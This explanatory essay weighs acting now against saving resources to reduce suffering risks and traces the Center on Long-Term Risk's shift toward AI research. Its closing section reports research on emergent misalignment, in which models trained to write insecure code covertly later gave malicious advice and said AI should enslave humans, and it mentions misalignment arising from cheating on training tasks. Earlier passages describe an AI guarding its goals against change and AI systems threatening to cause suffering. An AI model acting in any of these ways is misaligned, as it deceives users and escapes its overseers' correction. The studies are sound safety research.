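# Acting now or waiting: the timing of efforts to reduce suffering risks

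## The choice between acting now and saving for later

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of events that would cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts. This definition comes from *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), written by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor and published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works mainly on s-risks. "Significant" means significant relative to the expected future suffering that people can still affect, where "expected" means the average over possible futures weighted by their probability. People who want to reduce these risks have limited money and time. They can work on the risks now or build up resources for later, when the dangers may be closer and easier to understand.

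Althaus and Gloor wanted to distinguish suffering risks from existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. In one of their examples, an event creates 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10<sup>35</sup> happy ones. They count the event as a suffering risk even though the happy outnumber the unhappy ten billion to one and humanity has not lost its potential. Tobias Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, uses a different standard, which requires the suffering to exceed today's by several orders of magnitude. Factory farming does not meet that standard, although Baumann treats it as a close parallel. The two standards can give different results if the future is likely to be vast, because an event could then cause far more suffering than exists today and still be small compared with everything else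 at stake.

Baumann sorts suffering risks (s-risks) by how they would come about. In an incidental s-risk, suffering is a by-product of some other aim. For example, an advanced AI system might predict how people behave by simulating enormous numbers of minds, which might be able to suffer. An agential s-risk involves someone who wants to cause harm, such as a sadistic dictator with very powerful technology. A natural s-risk needs no powerful agent. The hunger, disease and predation that wild animals endure on Earth could be common on many planets, though Baumann finds this the least worrying possibility because there is no sign that life is widespread. Baumann also warns that all these examples are informed guesses and that risks nobody has thought of may outweigh them, so anyone who acts now is acting against the scenarios people can currently imagine.

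Most of these scenarios depend on technology that does not exist yet, above all transformative AI. This is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The AI transition is the period in which such AI arrives and the world adjusts to it. Anthony DiGiovanni gives several reasons for focusing on AI in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*. Software is easy to copy, so AI could carry out complex tasks on a larger scale than human labour can. An AI system with its own goals would also have reason to protect them from later change, since a successor with different goals would achieve less of what the system now aims for.

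Protected goals are one route to lock-in, a state in which some feature of the world becomes very hard to change. Space settlement could be another. DiGiovanni points out that if civilisations spread out before reflecting together on their values, the astronomical distances between them might leave them unable to coordinate on preventing suffering or on any other moral priority. Lock-in can therefore end the chance to prevent suffering long before the suffering begins, perhaps within a decade or two for a catastrophe that is centuries away.

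Looking that far ahead is hard, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can tell which present actions would help in the long run, a problem they call cluelessness. DiGiovanni suggests two ways to deal with this. People can try to steer away from near-term events that might lock in bad conditions, which requires forecasting only as far as the lock-in. They can also leave later generations better equipped, on the grounds that those generations will know more about the dangers. The first approach is direct work, which aims to reduce the risk itself. The second is capacity building, which includes research, training and recruiting meant to make later direct work more effective.

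### What there is to save

Money is the simplest thing to save, because it earns a return without any work by its owner and can later go to whichever problem turns out to matter. A donor can hold shares and give the proceeds away later in life, or endow a foundation that will spend the money after the donor's death.

Investing in people can also be a way to save for later, though it takes more upkeep than saving money. A group can recruit and train researchers who will do direct work years later, and an individual can spend the first part of a career building skills and contacts. Whether recruitment amounts to saving depends on what the recruits do next. Convergence Analysis, a research group that in 2020 mapped the questions behind the timing of altruistic work, quotes the Oxford researcher Philip Trammell, who argues that if a recruitment drive produces enthusiasts who spend everything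 the following year, it has only delayed the spending by a year.

Knowledge can grow without the saver's help, as scientists make discoveries, other donors try things out, and moral views change. This is a reason to wait. But Convergence Analysis treats learning that would happen only if the saver paid for it as a reason to spend early.

Credibility is hard to save for later. Research on concrete problems can earn academic standing and attract talented people, but outsiders may judge the same research premature, in which case its backers lose some of their standing. Saving can also hurt a movement's reputation, because one that mostly recruits recruiters and invests its funds may begin to look like a pyramid scheme. Convergence Analysis also notes this danger.

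### Patient and urgent strategies

A patient strategy builds up money, people or knowledge now to act mainly later. An urgent strategy spends most resources soon on work meant to change outcomes directly. Both terms are used within longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a moral priority, in debates about how the present compares with later periods. *The emerging school of patient longtermism* (2020), an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes patient longtermists as people who think today's threats are no more pressing than future ones and conclude that the main task is to prepare. *Urgent Longtermism*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, EA Forum, describes the rival belief that now is an unusually good time to influence the future.

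The two sides disagree about leverage, which is how much expected future suffering one more unit of resources prevents when spent at a given time. A period of unusually high leverage is called a hinge of history. Believing that a hinge will come within a lifetime does not settle whether to act now or save. Someone who expects the decisive years to fall in the 2050s might sensibly save until then.

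Convergence Analysis also considers other views about when the peak will come. People who think it is a few decades away may want much the same AI research as people who think it has already begun. If the peak is a century off, a long-lived foundation makes more sense. People who think it is probably thousands of years away, but might be now, could reasonably act as if it were now, because nobody can predict how their actions would affect events that far ahead.

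Patient and urgent longtermists both reject pure time preference, the economists' term for counting a benefit as smaller merely because it comes later. They agree that a day of agony in the year 2300 is as bad as a day of agony today. If anything, pure time preference would favour spending now. A philanthropic discount rate is the yearly rate at which an altruist should count later *resources* for less because they may be lost, diverted or useless by the time they are needed. An altruist can have a high philanthropic discount rate and still give future suffering full weight.

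An urgent strategy does not imply a preference for present-day causes. One donor might pay this year for a campaign against battery cages, while another pays this year for research on conflict between AI systems to try to prevent suffering centuries from now. Likewise, a case for giving later may not apply to long-term causes. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* argues for giving later but leaves open whether the argument extends to existential risk, since nobody has a simple model or an empirical finding on how the cost of reducing such risk changes over time. Estimating this is also hard for suffering risks. As Baumann notes, they lack clear feedback loops, so there is no record of past attempts from which to estimate a trend.

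### The break-even rule

Suppose a donor can either spend a sum now or invest it for $T$ years and spend it then. Write $L_0$ for leverage now and $L_T$ for leverage after $T$ years. Waiting is better, in expectation, when

$$\frac{L_T}{L_0}\times\big[(1+r)(1-e)(1-v)\big]^T > 1.$$

Here $r$ is the yearly return after inflation, and $e$ is the yearly chance of losing the money through expropriation (seizure, taxation, legal recovery or the collapse of property rights). The variable $v$ is the yearly chance of value drift, a change in the aims of a person, movement or institution after which the resources no longer serve the original goal. The square bracket gives the average value, after one year, of each unit saved, counting lost or diverted money as worth nothing. The leverage ratio then converts later resources into suffering prevented.

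The table compares two rates of drift, assuming for illustration a 30-year wait, a 5% return and a 0.5% yearly chance of loss.

| After 30 years | Drift of 2% a year | Drift of 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the investment if nothing goes wrong | 4.3 times | 4.3 times |
| Chance that the money has survived | 86% | 86% |
| Chance that the aims have survived | 55% | 4% |
| Expected resources per unit saved | 2.03 | 0.16 |
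| Leverage ratio at which waiting breaks even | 0.49 | 6.3 |

With 2% annual drift, resources about double in expectation, so waiting is better unless leverage falls by more than half. With 10% drift, only about 16% of the original resources remain, and later leverage must be over six times higher to compensate. Drift of roughly 4.3% a year cancels the whole return. A donor who revises their estimate of drift can therefore reach the opposite answer without changing their view of history. Informal surveys of individuals in the effective altruism movement suggest a rate near 10%, while 2% is optimistic for a committed donor with good legal safeguards.

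The doubling is an average of two very different outcomes. At 2% drift, a single donor has about a 47% chance of ending up with 4.3 times the original sum for the original purpose, and a 53% chance of ending up with nothing for it. A donor who is one of many need not worry much about those odds, provided that the others' money and aims do not fail at the same time. The sole funder of a line of work has more reason to worry.

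Treating value drift as a total loss is also pessimistic. Trustees who turned from suffering risks to ordinary animal welfare would still be doing some good by the founder's values, and Convergence Analysis acknowledges that values might drift towards ones the founder would have endorsed after more thought.

The leverage ratio is the hardest term to estimate. The *Investing to give report* from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their donations, calls the difference in cost-effectiveness between giving now and later the most important argument for investing and also the most uncertain, largely because of what donors can expect to learn in the meantime. Better knowledge raises the ratio. Growing interest from other funders lowers it, since they will take the best opportunities first, although those opportunities would open up again if the movement faded. Some opportunities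 do not exist yet, while others are temporary. For example, officials are easier to influence while they are drafting a law than after it has passed. Baumann argued in 2020 that, for suffering risks in particular, spending later is better on balance because serious ones are probably far off.

Lock-in affects the rule through the same ratio. If leverage stays constant until lock-in and then drops to zero, and there is an even chance of lock-in within the 30 years, expected later leverage is half of today's, which almost exactly cancels the doubling. A saver who sees lock-in coming could do better by spending before it happens, so the result depends on how much warning there is and how quickly money can be turned into useful work.

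### Work that belongs to both strategies

The rule applies to each additional unit of resources, so the answer can change as more is spent. If this year's first million pays for the best available projects and the next million pays for much weaker ones, a donor might spend the first and save the second. 80,000 Hours reports that even people who take the patient view seriously want to spend something today on the most pressing problems, usually AI safety. This is partly for patient reasons, since visible work on real problems helps build a lasting movement. The article adds that it is not obvious they want much less of this work than many urgent longtermists do. Most people give some weight to both views and differ over how much.

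Many activities are hard to classify as direct work or saving. Research can be either, depending on when somebody uses it. DiGiovanni describes studies of bargaining procedures that AI systems would have an incentive to adopt, so that they settle disputes by agreement and don't cause suffering as a tactic. Such a study is direct work if an AI company builds the procedure into its systems next year, but a form of saving if engineers first need it in 2045. Saving in this way has its own risks, because the systems may turn out to be nothing like the ones in the model, or the people who understood the result may have moved on. Researchers often cannot know when they begin whether a study will be direct work or saving.

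Some of this work has to start early even if it won't be used until much later. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by Convergence Analysis, compares it to building a skyscraper, where builders must finish each storey before starting the next, and extra workers at the end can't make up for a late start. Deep research may also have to be done in sequence. Ord is unsure how much lead time this justifies. Examples from business suggest a couple of years at most, and the earlier people start, the more likely they are to work on the wrong problem.

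## 2011–2015: The first arguments over giving now or later

The first arguments over giving now or later were mostly about global poverty. Donors sometimes asked GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, whether to give this year or save and give more later. In *Give now or give later?*, its co-founder Karnofsky (2011) leaned towards giving now. A gift can also earn a kind of interest, because people who gain more control over their lives can do more for others. Karnofsky guessed that this rate was higher than the return on savings. Unlike donors, savers are paid for providing money, so donors should find more unmet need.

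### Returns on savings and returns on gifts

In *Giving now vs. later*, Paul Christiano (2013) agreed that gifts compound but thought the conclusion was wrong. The world's poorest people may earn over 20% a year on what they invest, compared with about 5% for shares. But the benefits of a gift spread to more and more people, until the donor is in effect contributing to everything everyone does. From then on, the benefits grow only as fast as the world economy.

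In symbols, let $r$ be the yearly return on savings, $g$ the growth rate of the world economy, and $M_t$ the extra multiplier that a gift made in year $t$ earns before its benefits spread out. A dollar saved until year $t$ and then given away has produced, by some distant year $H$,

$$(1+r)^t \times M_t \times (1+g)^{H-t}.$$

Waiting one more year adds a year of market returns and removes a year of ordinary growth. Waiting is therefore better unless the multiplier is falling faster than the gap between $r$ and $g$, which Christiano conservatively put at 1–2% a year. The early burst of high returns, 15 years at five points above growth, doubles the value of a gift, but the donor gets that doubling whether they give this year or next.

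A reader objected that real interest rates rarely exceed world economic growth of about 3%. The objection is fair for bank deposits but less so for shares.

Neither savings nor the benefits of gifts can grow faster than the economy forever. Wiblin (2015), in *An under-appreciated observation about giving now vs later*, pointed out that if the benefits of gifts kept compounding at 20%, a few small acts of charity would soon account for all the good in the world. *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach* repeats a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson that money growing at 2% a year would multiply by 10<sup>100</sup> over 12,000 years. Christiano noted that an investor whose returns exceeded economic growth for long enough would end up owning everything.

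In April 2013 Hanson told donors in Berkeley to invest their money and give it away shortly before they died. He argued that investment returns had exceeded economic growth for 3,000 years. Scott Alexander reported the talk in Slate Star Codex's *Investment and Inefficient Charity* (2013). A favourite example was Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790 and left £1,000 each to Philadelphia and Boston to invest for 200 years. According to *Parable of the Multiplier Hole*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, the two funds grew 35-fold and 76-fold after inflation. That is 1.8% and 2.2% a year, less than the American economy grew over the same period.

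Hanson soon dropped the comparison with growth. Overcoming Bias' *If More Now, Less Later* argued that any positive return is enough to justify giving later, provided that people will need help as much then as they do now. Hanson reasoned that someone who saves a dollar must expect the proceeds to help them more in the future than anything they could have bought today, including medicine and training. This also applies to recipients of charity, unless they save nothing and borrow all they can, so a donor who invests first can help them more later. Hanson accepted that donors should give now if they think good recipients are running out, or that this is an unusual time of need or danger.

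Those exceptions matter a lot for suffering risks. Most of the possible victims do not exist yet, so nobody can infer when they would want help from their saving habits. Their need may well be greater later, but a donor has to act before lock-in.

It is also unclear whether a donor worried about suffering risks should count the whole return on savings or only the part above economic growth. The whole return counts if a research project will cost the same in ten years. But if influence over AI depends on a donor's share of all the money spent trying to gain it, savings that only keep pace with the economy buy no extra influence.

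Elie Hassenfeld of GiveWell, speaking at the same event, replied to Hanson that the best opportunities were disappearing. Childhood vaccination was the most cost-effective form of charity in the 1960s, but by 2013 about 80% of children were getting vaccines and the rest were very hard to reach. GiveWell's *Is the world getting better?* (2013) supported this with charts of falling child deaths. There is no comparable sign that suffering risks are shrinking on their own.

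Alexander's own reply was more relevant to suffering risks. Alexander expected a technological singularity, a drastic transformation of the world by technology, within about a century. Influencing it might be an exceptionally good use of money, and one that would no longer be available in 50 years. The singularity might also kill everyone before the saver had given anything, or make malaria nets unnecessary.

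Alexander then estimated that a gift of $10,000 to Ethiopia would be worth about $150,000 after 50 years, while the same sum invested at 7% would grow to about $300,000. After allowing for the chance that the world would end or no longer need charity before then, he found that saving was better unless that chance was above roughly 70%. He had expected the opposite result and warned that the calculation had many problems. For suffering risks, the biggest problem is that both options spend the money on Ethiopia, so the calculation leaves out Alexander's first point, that the chance to influence the singularity might be temporary.

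### The haste consideration

Christiano allowed one possible exception to the rule that gifts end up growing no faster than the economy. Supporting a growing community of altruists might work like an investment, because new members would put their own resources into whatever looked best next. Wage (2012) had already used this idea in *The haste consideration* to argue for acting quickly.

Wage compared two lives. In the first, you do nothing altruistic for two years and then spend the rest of your life improving the world. In the second, you spend those two years persuading one person to become at least as effective an altruist as you would have been, and then stop. The second life does at least as much good as the first, because the recruit replaces you. Wage thought most people could find such a recruit in under two years if they were strategic, and concluded that recruiting is very valuable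 and that the next two years may matter more than all the years after them. Someone who recruits and then also does the later work could double their lifetime's impact.

The argument assumes that the recruit would otherwise have done nothing altruistic. In *Giving Now Currently Seems to Beat Giving Later* (2013), Peter Wildeford made a similar argument about money, also assuming that the new donors would not have given without the recruiter.

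Tomasik, in *The Haste Consideration, Revisited*, wrote as someone whose main aim is to reduce suffering. If one person can become two in two years, altruistic effort seems to earn about 41% a year. Tomasik objected that a movement cannot keep growing like that. It is more likely to follow a logistic curve, which climbs steeply and then flattens as the movement runs out of people to persuade. Tomasik gave this example, in which each number is the size of something in one period:

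1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 36, 46, and then 50 in each of the 15 remaining periods.

The total is 884. Starting one period ahead removes the 1 at the beginning and adds another 50 at the end, which brings the total to 933. The head start adds 5.5% over the whole future, although it seems to double everything in the early periods.

Tomasik's correction applies to the value of starting sooner. Recruiting can still matter enormously if it determines whether a concern, such as concern for wild animals, ever catches on. But a movement's current growth rate is a poor guide to how much worse it would be to start a year later. Tomasik tested Wage's reasoning on the 1970s. If a movement was growing at 50% a year, that reasoning would make one year of work in 1975 worth almost 200,000 years of work in 2005. Even the logistic curve may overstate the value of an early start, since most past movements have died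 out, and starting early may only bring forward the peak and the decline.

Advanced AI could bring some of the urgency back. If it locks in values when it arrives, a cause's level of support at that moment matters, rather than the total over all time. The table applies this to Tomasik's sequence.

| Lock-in happens in | Support without a head start | Support with a head start | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
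| Period 3 | 4 | 7 | 75% |
| Period 5 | 14 | 24 | 71% |
| Period 7 | 36 | 46 | 28% |
| Period 8 | 46 | 50 | 9% |
| Period 10 | 50 | 50 | 0% |

Tomasik therefore concluded that haste may be roughly right if AI comes soon and the movement is still growing quickly when it does.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety, wrote of preferring $10 million immediately to $20 million in five years. Tomasik calculated that this implies a discount of about 15% a year, or 10% after allowing for stock-market returns. Over 30 years, a 10% rate would make early money 17 times as valuable as late money, which Tomasik found implausible for altruism in general because new opportunities appear as old ones close. But a donor who cares only about suffering risks may not find comparable opportunities later if the best chances to reduce those risks end with an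 AI lock-in.

### A recruit who might have joined anyway

An invented example can help test whether the haste argument holds under more realistic assumptions. Suppose a researcher gives up two years of direct work to recruit one person, who then works for 40 years until a fixed retirement date. On Wage's assumptions, the researcher gains 40 years of work in exchange for two.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the recruit would have joined unprompted three years later. The expected gain falls to $0.7\times3+0.3\times40=14.1$ years. Suppose also that the best projects already have someone working on them, so a year of the recruit's work is worth only 40% of a year of the researcher's. That leaves a gain of 5.6 years, or 3.6 after subtracting the two years spent. Recruiting is still better than direct work, but by much less than in Wage's version.

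The case for hurrying is much weaker. If the researcher waits five years, anyone who was going to join unprompted will have done so, and the researcher can skip the effort. In the other 30% of cases, the recruit works for 35 years instead of 40. The expected net gain is again 3.6 years, so the delay makes almost no difference, provided the person is still open to persuasion. Toby Ord made a similar point in a comment that Tomasik quotes, saying that if only four people are interested in a cause, an organiser might convince them all early or later.

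A deadline changes the answer again. If lock-in comes ten years from now and only earlier work counts, recruiting today takes two years and gains an expected 1.8, so direct work is slightly better. A near deadline makes early work more urgent but leaves recruits less time to make up for the effort of finding them. These figures would improve if recruits went on to recruit others and worsen if recruits quit. Surveys of how many quit came only later.

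### Matching the work to the moment

Ord thought the best time to work depends on the kind of work. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, dated July 2014, gives one main reason to wait, which Ord calls nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take or what would help. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety might find that another risk was larger, that policy mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway.

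Nearsightedness is a serious problem for suffering risks, where even the list of scenarios is mostly guesswork. A researcher might spend ten years studying suffering in simulated minds and then learn that sadistic dictators were the greater danger. The work could also turn out to be harmful. Tomasik reported that, after years of study, estimates of the cost-effectiveness of different options had changed by factors of up to 100, and that they might sometimes change sign.

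Ord's first reason for working early is course setting, or finding out whether a movement is heading in the wrong direction and correcting it. This matters most when the wrong direction is harmful. Tomasik, for example, fears that preventing some kinds of human extinction would increase total suffering by making space colonisation more likely. If he is right, people who want to reduce suffering should want to know before new recruits build careers on preventing extinction.

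Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep, such as training, political influence or a more stable organisation. Early gains are useful for longer. If only a few small groups study suffering risks, keeping one from collapsing could preserve years of expertise.

Growth means using labour or money now to have more of it later. Ord thought an hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work, but warned that fast growth could also change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. Suffering reducers have particular reason to worry about a change in values, because an altruistic movement can grow tenfold without gaining many members who prioritise preventing suffering, and some of the newcomers may want to spread life as widely as possible.

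The remaining reason is that some research has to be done in sequence, as with Ord's skyscraper. Ord judged it quite plausible that specific research done now was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while labour spent on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much now as later. Ord therefore recommended about a decade weighted towards course setting, self-improvement and growth, with more research on specific risks after that. Ord made an exception for some early research, which would help to show which risks were credible, win academic respect and give a young movement something concrete to offer.

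This advice depended on the forecasts of the time. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. Those dates were 25 to 35 years away. If the AI transition comes sooner, nearsightedness is less of a reason to delay, and growth has less time to produce benefits. Even on Ord's schedule, the shift towards specific research would begin around 2024.

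Tomasik also considered whether suffering reducers should work on the far future or on suffering they can clearly prevent today. The future could contain so many minds that even a tiny chance of improving it seems to outweigh everything else. But all charities affect the long run somewhat, so those that aim at it are probably not even thousands of times better than the rest. Tomasik thought that the chance of accidentally making the far future worse was often close to 50%. By early 2015 AI seemed less urgent, because Elon Musk had just given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, possibly more than MIRI had received in donations over the previous decade.

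On balance, Tomasik found the case for far-future work somewhat stronger, and thought it better to build the capacity to study such questions than to act quickly on the latest speculative argument. Tomasik still wanted at least 40% of resources to go to short-term work such as humane slaughter, because of a strong feeling that ignoring present agony would be wrong.

### MacAskill's framework

In 2019 the philosopher William MacAskill combined these arguments in a scoring system in *When should an effective altruist donate?*. Donors score each of six factors from 1 to 7: special obligations to people alive now or later, changing opportunities, knowledge, values, growth in the number of like-minded donors, and the amount of money available. Low scores favour giving now, high scores favour giving later, and a total of 24 favours neither.

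MacAskill suspected that the amount of money, which gets the most attention, might be the least important factor. Money invested at 5% for 30 years grows 4.3-fold, which is small compared with the differences between programmes. Saving a life cost the US government about $7 million at the margin, while a donor could do it with malaria nets for about $3,500. Someone who learned this and changed their giving accordingly would do 2,000 times as much good.

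MacAskill warned donors not to put much weight on the total, partly because splitting one factor into several would make it count for more. Adding up scores is especially risky when lock-in is possible. A donor who expects lock-in next year can score opportunities no lower than 1, three points below neutral, and high scores on other factors could cancel that out. But money that arrives after lock-in may be worthless, however much there is. Multiplying the factors together avoids this problem.

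MacAskill also described a strategy called "watch then pounce", in which a donor saves until an unusually good opportunity appears. This can be better than giving now even if ordinary opportunities are getting worse. Suppose the best option today is worth 1 per dollar and gets 20% worse each year, but each year brings a 10% chance of a new option worth 2. After seven years there is a 52% chance that the new option has appeared, so waiting is worth about 1.04 per dollar, compared with 1 for giving now.

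MacAskill's example leaves out investment returns and losses. With a 5% return, a 0.5% yearly chance of expropriation and 10% yearly value drift, a donor willing to wait indefinitely gets about 1.22 per dollar. The same drift would ruin a fixed 30-year plan, but here the average wait for an opportunity is only ten years. Adding a 5% yearly chance of a lock-in that makes the money useless lowers the value to about 0.91, which makes giving now the better choice.

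## 2013–2026: How suffering-risk organisations changed their priorities

Ord advised a young movement to spend about a decade on growth and course setting before doing much research on specific risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) took a similar path, and its published plans and reviews show which projects it dropped and why. Tomasik co-founded CLR in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), according to the EA Forum's entries *Brian Tomasik* and *Center on Long-Term Risk*.

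### From animals and aid to AI

FRI belonged to the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a charity in Switzerland and Germany that ran many other projects. One of them, Raising for Effective Giving, persuaded professional poker players to give about $5.2 million to charities in 2018. According to *Effective Altruism Foundation plans for 2020*, EAF also worked on farm and wild animals, and its ballot initiative raised Zurich's yearly development aid budget from $3 million to $8 million.

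By 2015 FRI's staff thought that their best chance of affecting the far future was to influence how AI turned out. *Identifying Plausible Paths to Impact and their Strategic Implications*, an internal paper from that year, set out their plan to do research and gather people, money and reputation until they found an intervention worth more than further research. They would then put everything into that intervention, their "path to impact". In *Our Mission*, Gloor wrote that FRI would end its research and spend all its remaining funds on implementation once further study seemed unlikely to change its conclusions. By 2026 CLR had not made this planned switch to direct work and was still mainly a research organisation.

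The possible paths included humane fish slaughter, spreading concern for suffering, and international cooperation to prevent AI arms races. Staff were most hopeful about "fail-safe" measures, which would make an AI system cause less suffering if its developers lost control of it. Few other people cared how one AI failure differed from another, so almost no one else worked in the field. Staff also called the arrival of advanced AI a "hard deadline". If it came soon, slow methods such as spreading values might achieve nothing.

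Over the next few years, EAF gave up most of its other work. *Our plans for 2019* (Torges and Vollmer, 2018) described handing community building in the German-speaking countries to other groups. The wild-animal project merged with another group in January 2019 and became independent. EAF kept the poker fundraising but stopped trying to expand it, because raising money for other charities did little for its main priorities. Torges and Vollmer thought the change had come too slowly, since EAF's old fundraising methods did not suit the individual scholars and little-known research groups it now wanted to support. These projects contributed little to the AI research, though several continued elsewhere. Sentience Politics, an EAF spin-off, collected the 100,000 signatures needed for a Swiss vote on banning factory farming.

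### Surrogate goals and conflict between AI systems

One early fail-safe idea was the surrogate goal. Suppose one AI system threatens to make people suffer unless another hands over resources. The designers of the threatened system could have given it an extra goal that matters to nobody, such as preventing the display of a certain pattern of pixels, and made it respond to threats against that goal the same way it responds to threats against people. The blackmailer could then threaten to display the pixels instead, and nobody would suffer if it carried out the threat. This works only if the blackmailer believes that the other system cares about the pixels, and only if the blackmailer loses nothing by switching targets.

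According to *Research*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's catalogue of its output, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work at FRI in 2016, and Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post. In 2018 it was one of the main examples of the fail-safe measures FRI planned to study.

By 2019, FRI's main subject had become conflict between AI systems, including threats. Its staff believed that threats against altruistic values, made by AI systems or by people using them, might be among the largest sources of expected suffering. They also thought suffering risks from conflict were unusually tractable and neglected. Jesse Clifton, then a doctoral student in statistics, was the main author of a research agenda on how AI systems might make credible promises, bargain peacefully and deal with human overseers. The agenda left out sadism, the rights of digital minds and several other subjects that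 EAF still considered very important.

EAF also cut back its public moral advocacy. Until 2018, people working on suffering risks had collaborated little with people trying to prevent human extinction, some of whom had criticised EAF's approach. EAF said it shifted towards research in response to such feedback, and that it considered the research more pressing anyway. With Nick Beckstead of the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker, it wrote guidelines that encouraged authors to discuss pessimistic views of the future with more nuance and to mention moral uncertainty. EAF expected the guidelines to make major funders more interested in suffering risks, and in 2019 Open Philanthropy gave it $1 million over two years. A commenter on EAF's plans objected that people with suffering-focused views were being asked to weaken their own case, while the guidelines for others only asked them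 to mention problems they should already care about. EAF replied that both sets of guidelines made similar requests and that most people consulted had approved of them.

In March 2020 FRI renamed itself the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). CLR (2020) explained that the old name sounded grandiose for such a small group, and that its strategy was now to build a research community. It kept "suffering" in the tagline but out of the name, because academics tended to associate the word with charity or activism for near-term causes.

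The conflict agenda soon attracted more money than CLR was spending. CLR advised the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a funder later renamed Macroscopic Ventures, which committed $15 million to establish the Cooperative AI Foundation and gave $3 million to a related laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. The two grants totalled nearly five times the combined budgets that CLR and EAF had planned for 2019 to 2021. CLR's advice was only part of the reason for the grants, so they don't show precisely how much its research achieved. In 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation helped pay for CLR's own experiments, so some of the early field building eventually brought funding to CLR.

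Finding a path to impact was harder. Six years after the paper on paths to impact, CLR said in *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* that its best ideas for reducing suffering risks were still either indirect, such as doing more research, or not robust enough to carry out. Some staff had begun to study how to make decisions under deep uncertainty after long discussions about how efforts to shape the future could do serious harm.

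### From malevolent people to malevolent AI

In 2020 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) made malevolence its second focus. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, David Althaus and Baumann had pointed out that highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic dictators were involved in some of the worst catastrophes in history. They suggested developing tests for these traits that people could not fake, which might help keep malevolent candidates out of very powerful jobs. CLR also planned technical work on how an AI system might come to want suffering for its own sake.

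The work then stalled because a key member of staff was ill for most of 2021. By the end of 2022 malevolence was no longer one of CLR's named research programmes, although its conflict researchers were studying how to keep AI systems from developing a preference for conflict. The study of human leaders faded from CLR's plans, but its work on AI continued to address sadism and spite. Three of the conflict researchers published *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* in 2023. In 2025 CLR researchers tested whether training a model on zero-sum games would make it spiteful in other settings. They have not published the result.

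### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals led to the more general idea of a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change to the way agents bargain that leaves no party worse off, whatever strategies they started with. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer published a formal account in 2021. A successful surrogate goal is one example, because the threatened side avoids the real harm and the blackmailer loses nothing.

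Another kind of SPI uses renegotiation. Suppose two AI systems are dividing a resource worth 10, and any efficient settlement gives each between 2 and 8, for a total of 10. If both insist on 8, they fight and each gets −50. If each system runs a program the other can read, each program can include a clause that replaces the fight with something better for both, provided the other program has a matching clause.

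DiGiovanni, Clifton and Nicolas Macé proved that, under mild conditions on what the players believe, each player prefers to use renegotiation. Each also prefers to be willing to renegotiate at least to the point where it receives its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, which is 2 in this example. Both systems can therefore count on at least 2 instead of −50. The researchers also proved that renegotiation guarantees nothing above that level, so the systems may still settle for much less than the full 10.

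Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) appeal to CLR because neither side has to give up bargaining power. DiGiovanni (2026) adds in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that the two sides need not agree about what is fair. That makes SPIs easier to recommend to companies and governments that distrust each other.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) thinks AI systems will probably use SPIs by default, but it worries that an early system, or a person supervising one, might first make a commitment that rules them out. Daniel Kokotajlo described a similar danger in 2019, in work that EAF funded. Agents who gain by committing first may rush into commitments that end in disaster. If CLR is right, work on SPIs has a deadline well before any conflict starts, and leaving the problem to more capable AI systems later might not make up for missing it.

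In 2025 CLR began drafting policies for AI companies that would make SPIs more likely. Nine years after Oesterheld's proposal, it was also still studying how attempts to promote SPIs might undermine them. CLR's *Summer Update 2026* described three lines of work: testing whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out SPIs, clarifying the underlying theory, and automating some of the research. CLR had very little staff capacity for this agenda and was running a four-week course in August to find more people.

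### The turn to language models

CLR's machine-learning work in 2020 used multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error how to deal with one another. By 2022 CLR had started evaluating language models instead. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022*, it cited general arguments that anyone hoping to influence advanced AI should experiment with existing systems. CLR was still interested in cooperation, and one of its first projects on language models was a dataset for testing how they behave when they could cooperate. CLR also ran short of money that year, so it cut its planned 2023 budget by 30%, and staff took voluntary pay cuts.

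Clifton stepped down as CLR's executive director in January 2025. In *2025 Plans*, Mia Taylor and Tristan Cook (2025) then announced that most research would go into an "externally legible" agenda on language models. They reasoned that many promising ways to reduce suffering risks depended on AI companies, government AI safety institutes and other safety researchers, so CLR needed expertise and a reputation that these groups would respect. They classed this as capacity-building research. They considered studying how models behave in long interactions with each other, or how AI could help with strategy research, but CLR chose to study personas.

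A persona is a set of character traits that tend to appear together in a model's behaviour. CLR's researchers think a malicious persona would be especially dangerous, because a powerful system with spiteful or sadistic traits might cause suffering deliberately. Their first results came from a study in which Jan Betley and colleagues, including CLR's Niels Warncke, trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. Unexpectedly, the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and asserted that AI should enslave humans, giving misaligned answers in up to half of cases. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It did not happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

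Daniel Tan, Warncke and colleagues then developed a countermeasure called inoculation prompting. They add a short instruction asking for the unwanted trait during training, then leave it out afterwards. Because the instruction already accounts for the bad behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model to change its general character. Anthropic found that the method also works against misalignment that models pick up from cheating on training tasks. But later experiments showed that prompts resembling the instruction can still bring out the trait. Nobody could have planned this research in 2013, because it depends on general-purpose language models that outsiders can retrain.

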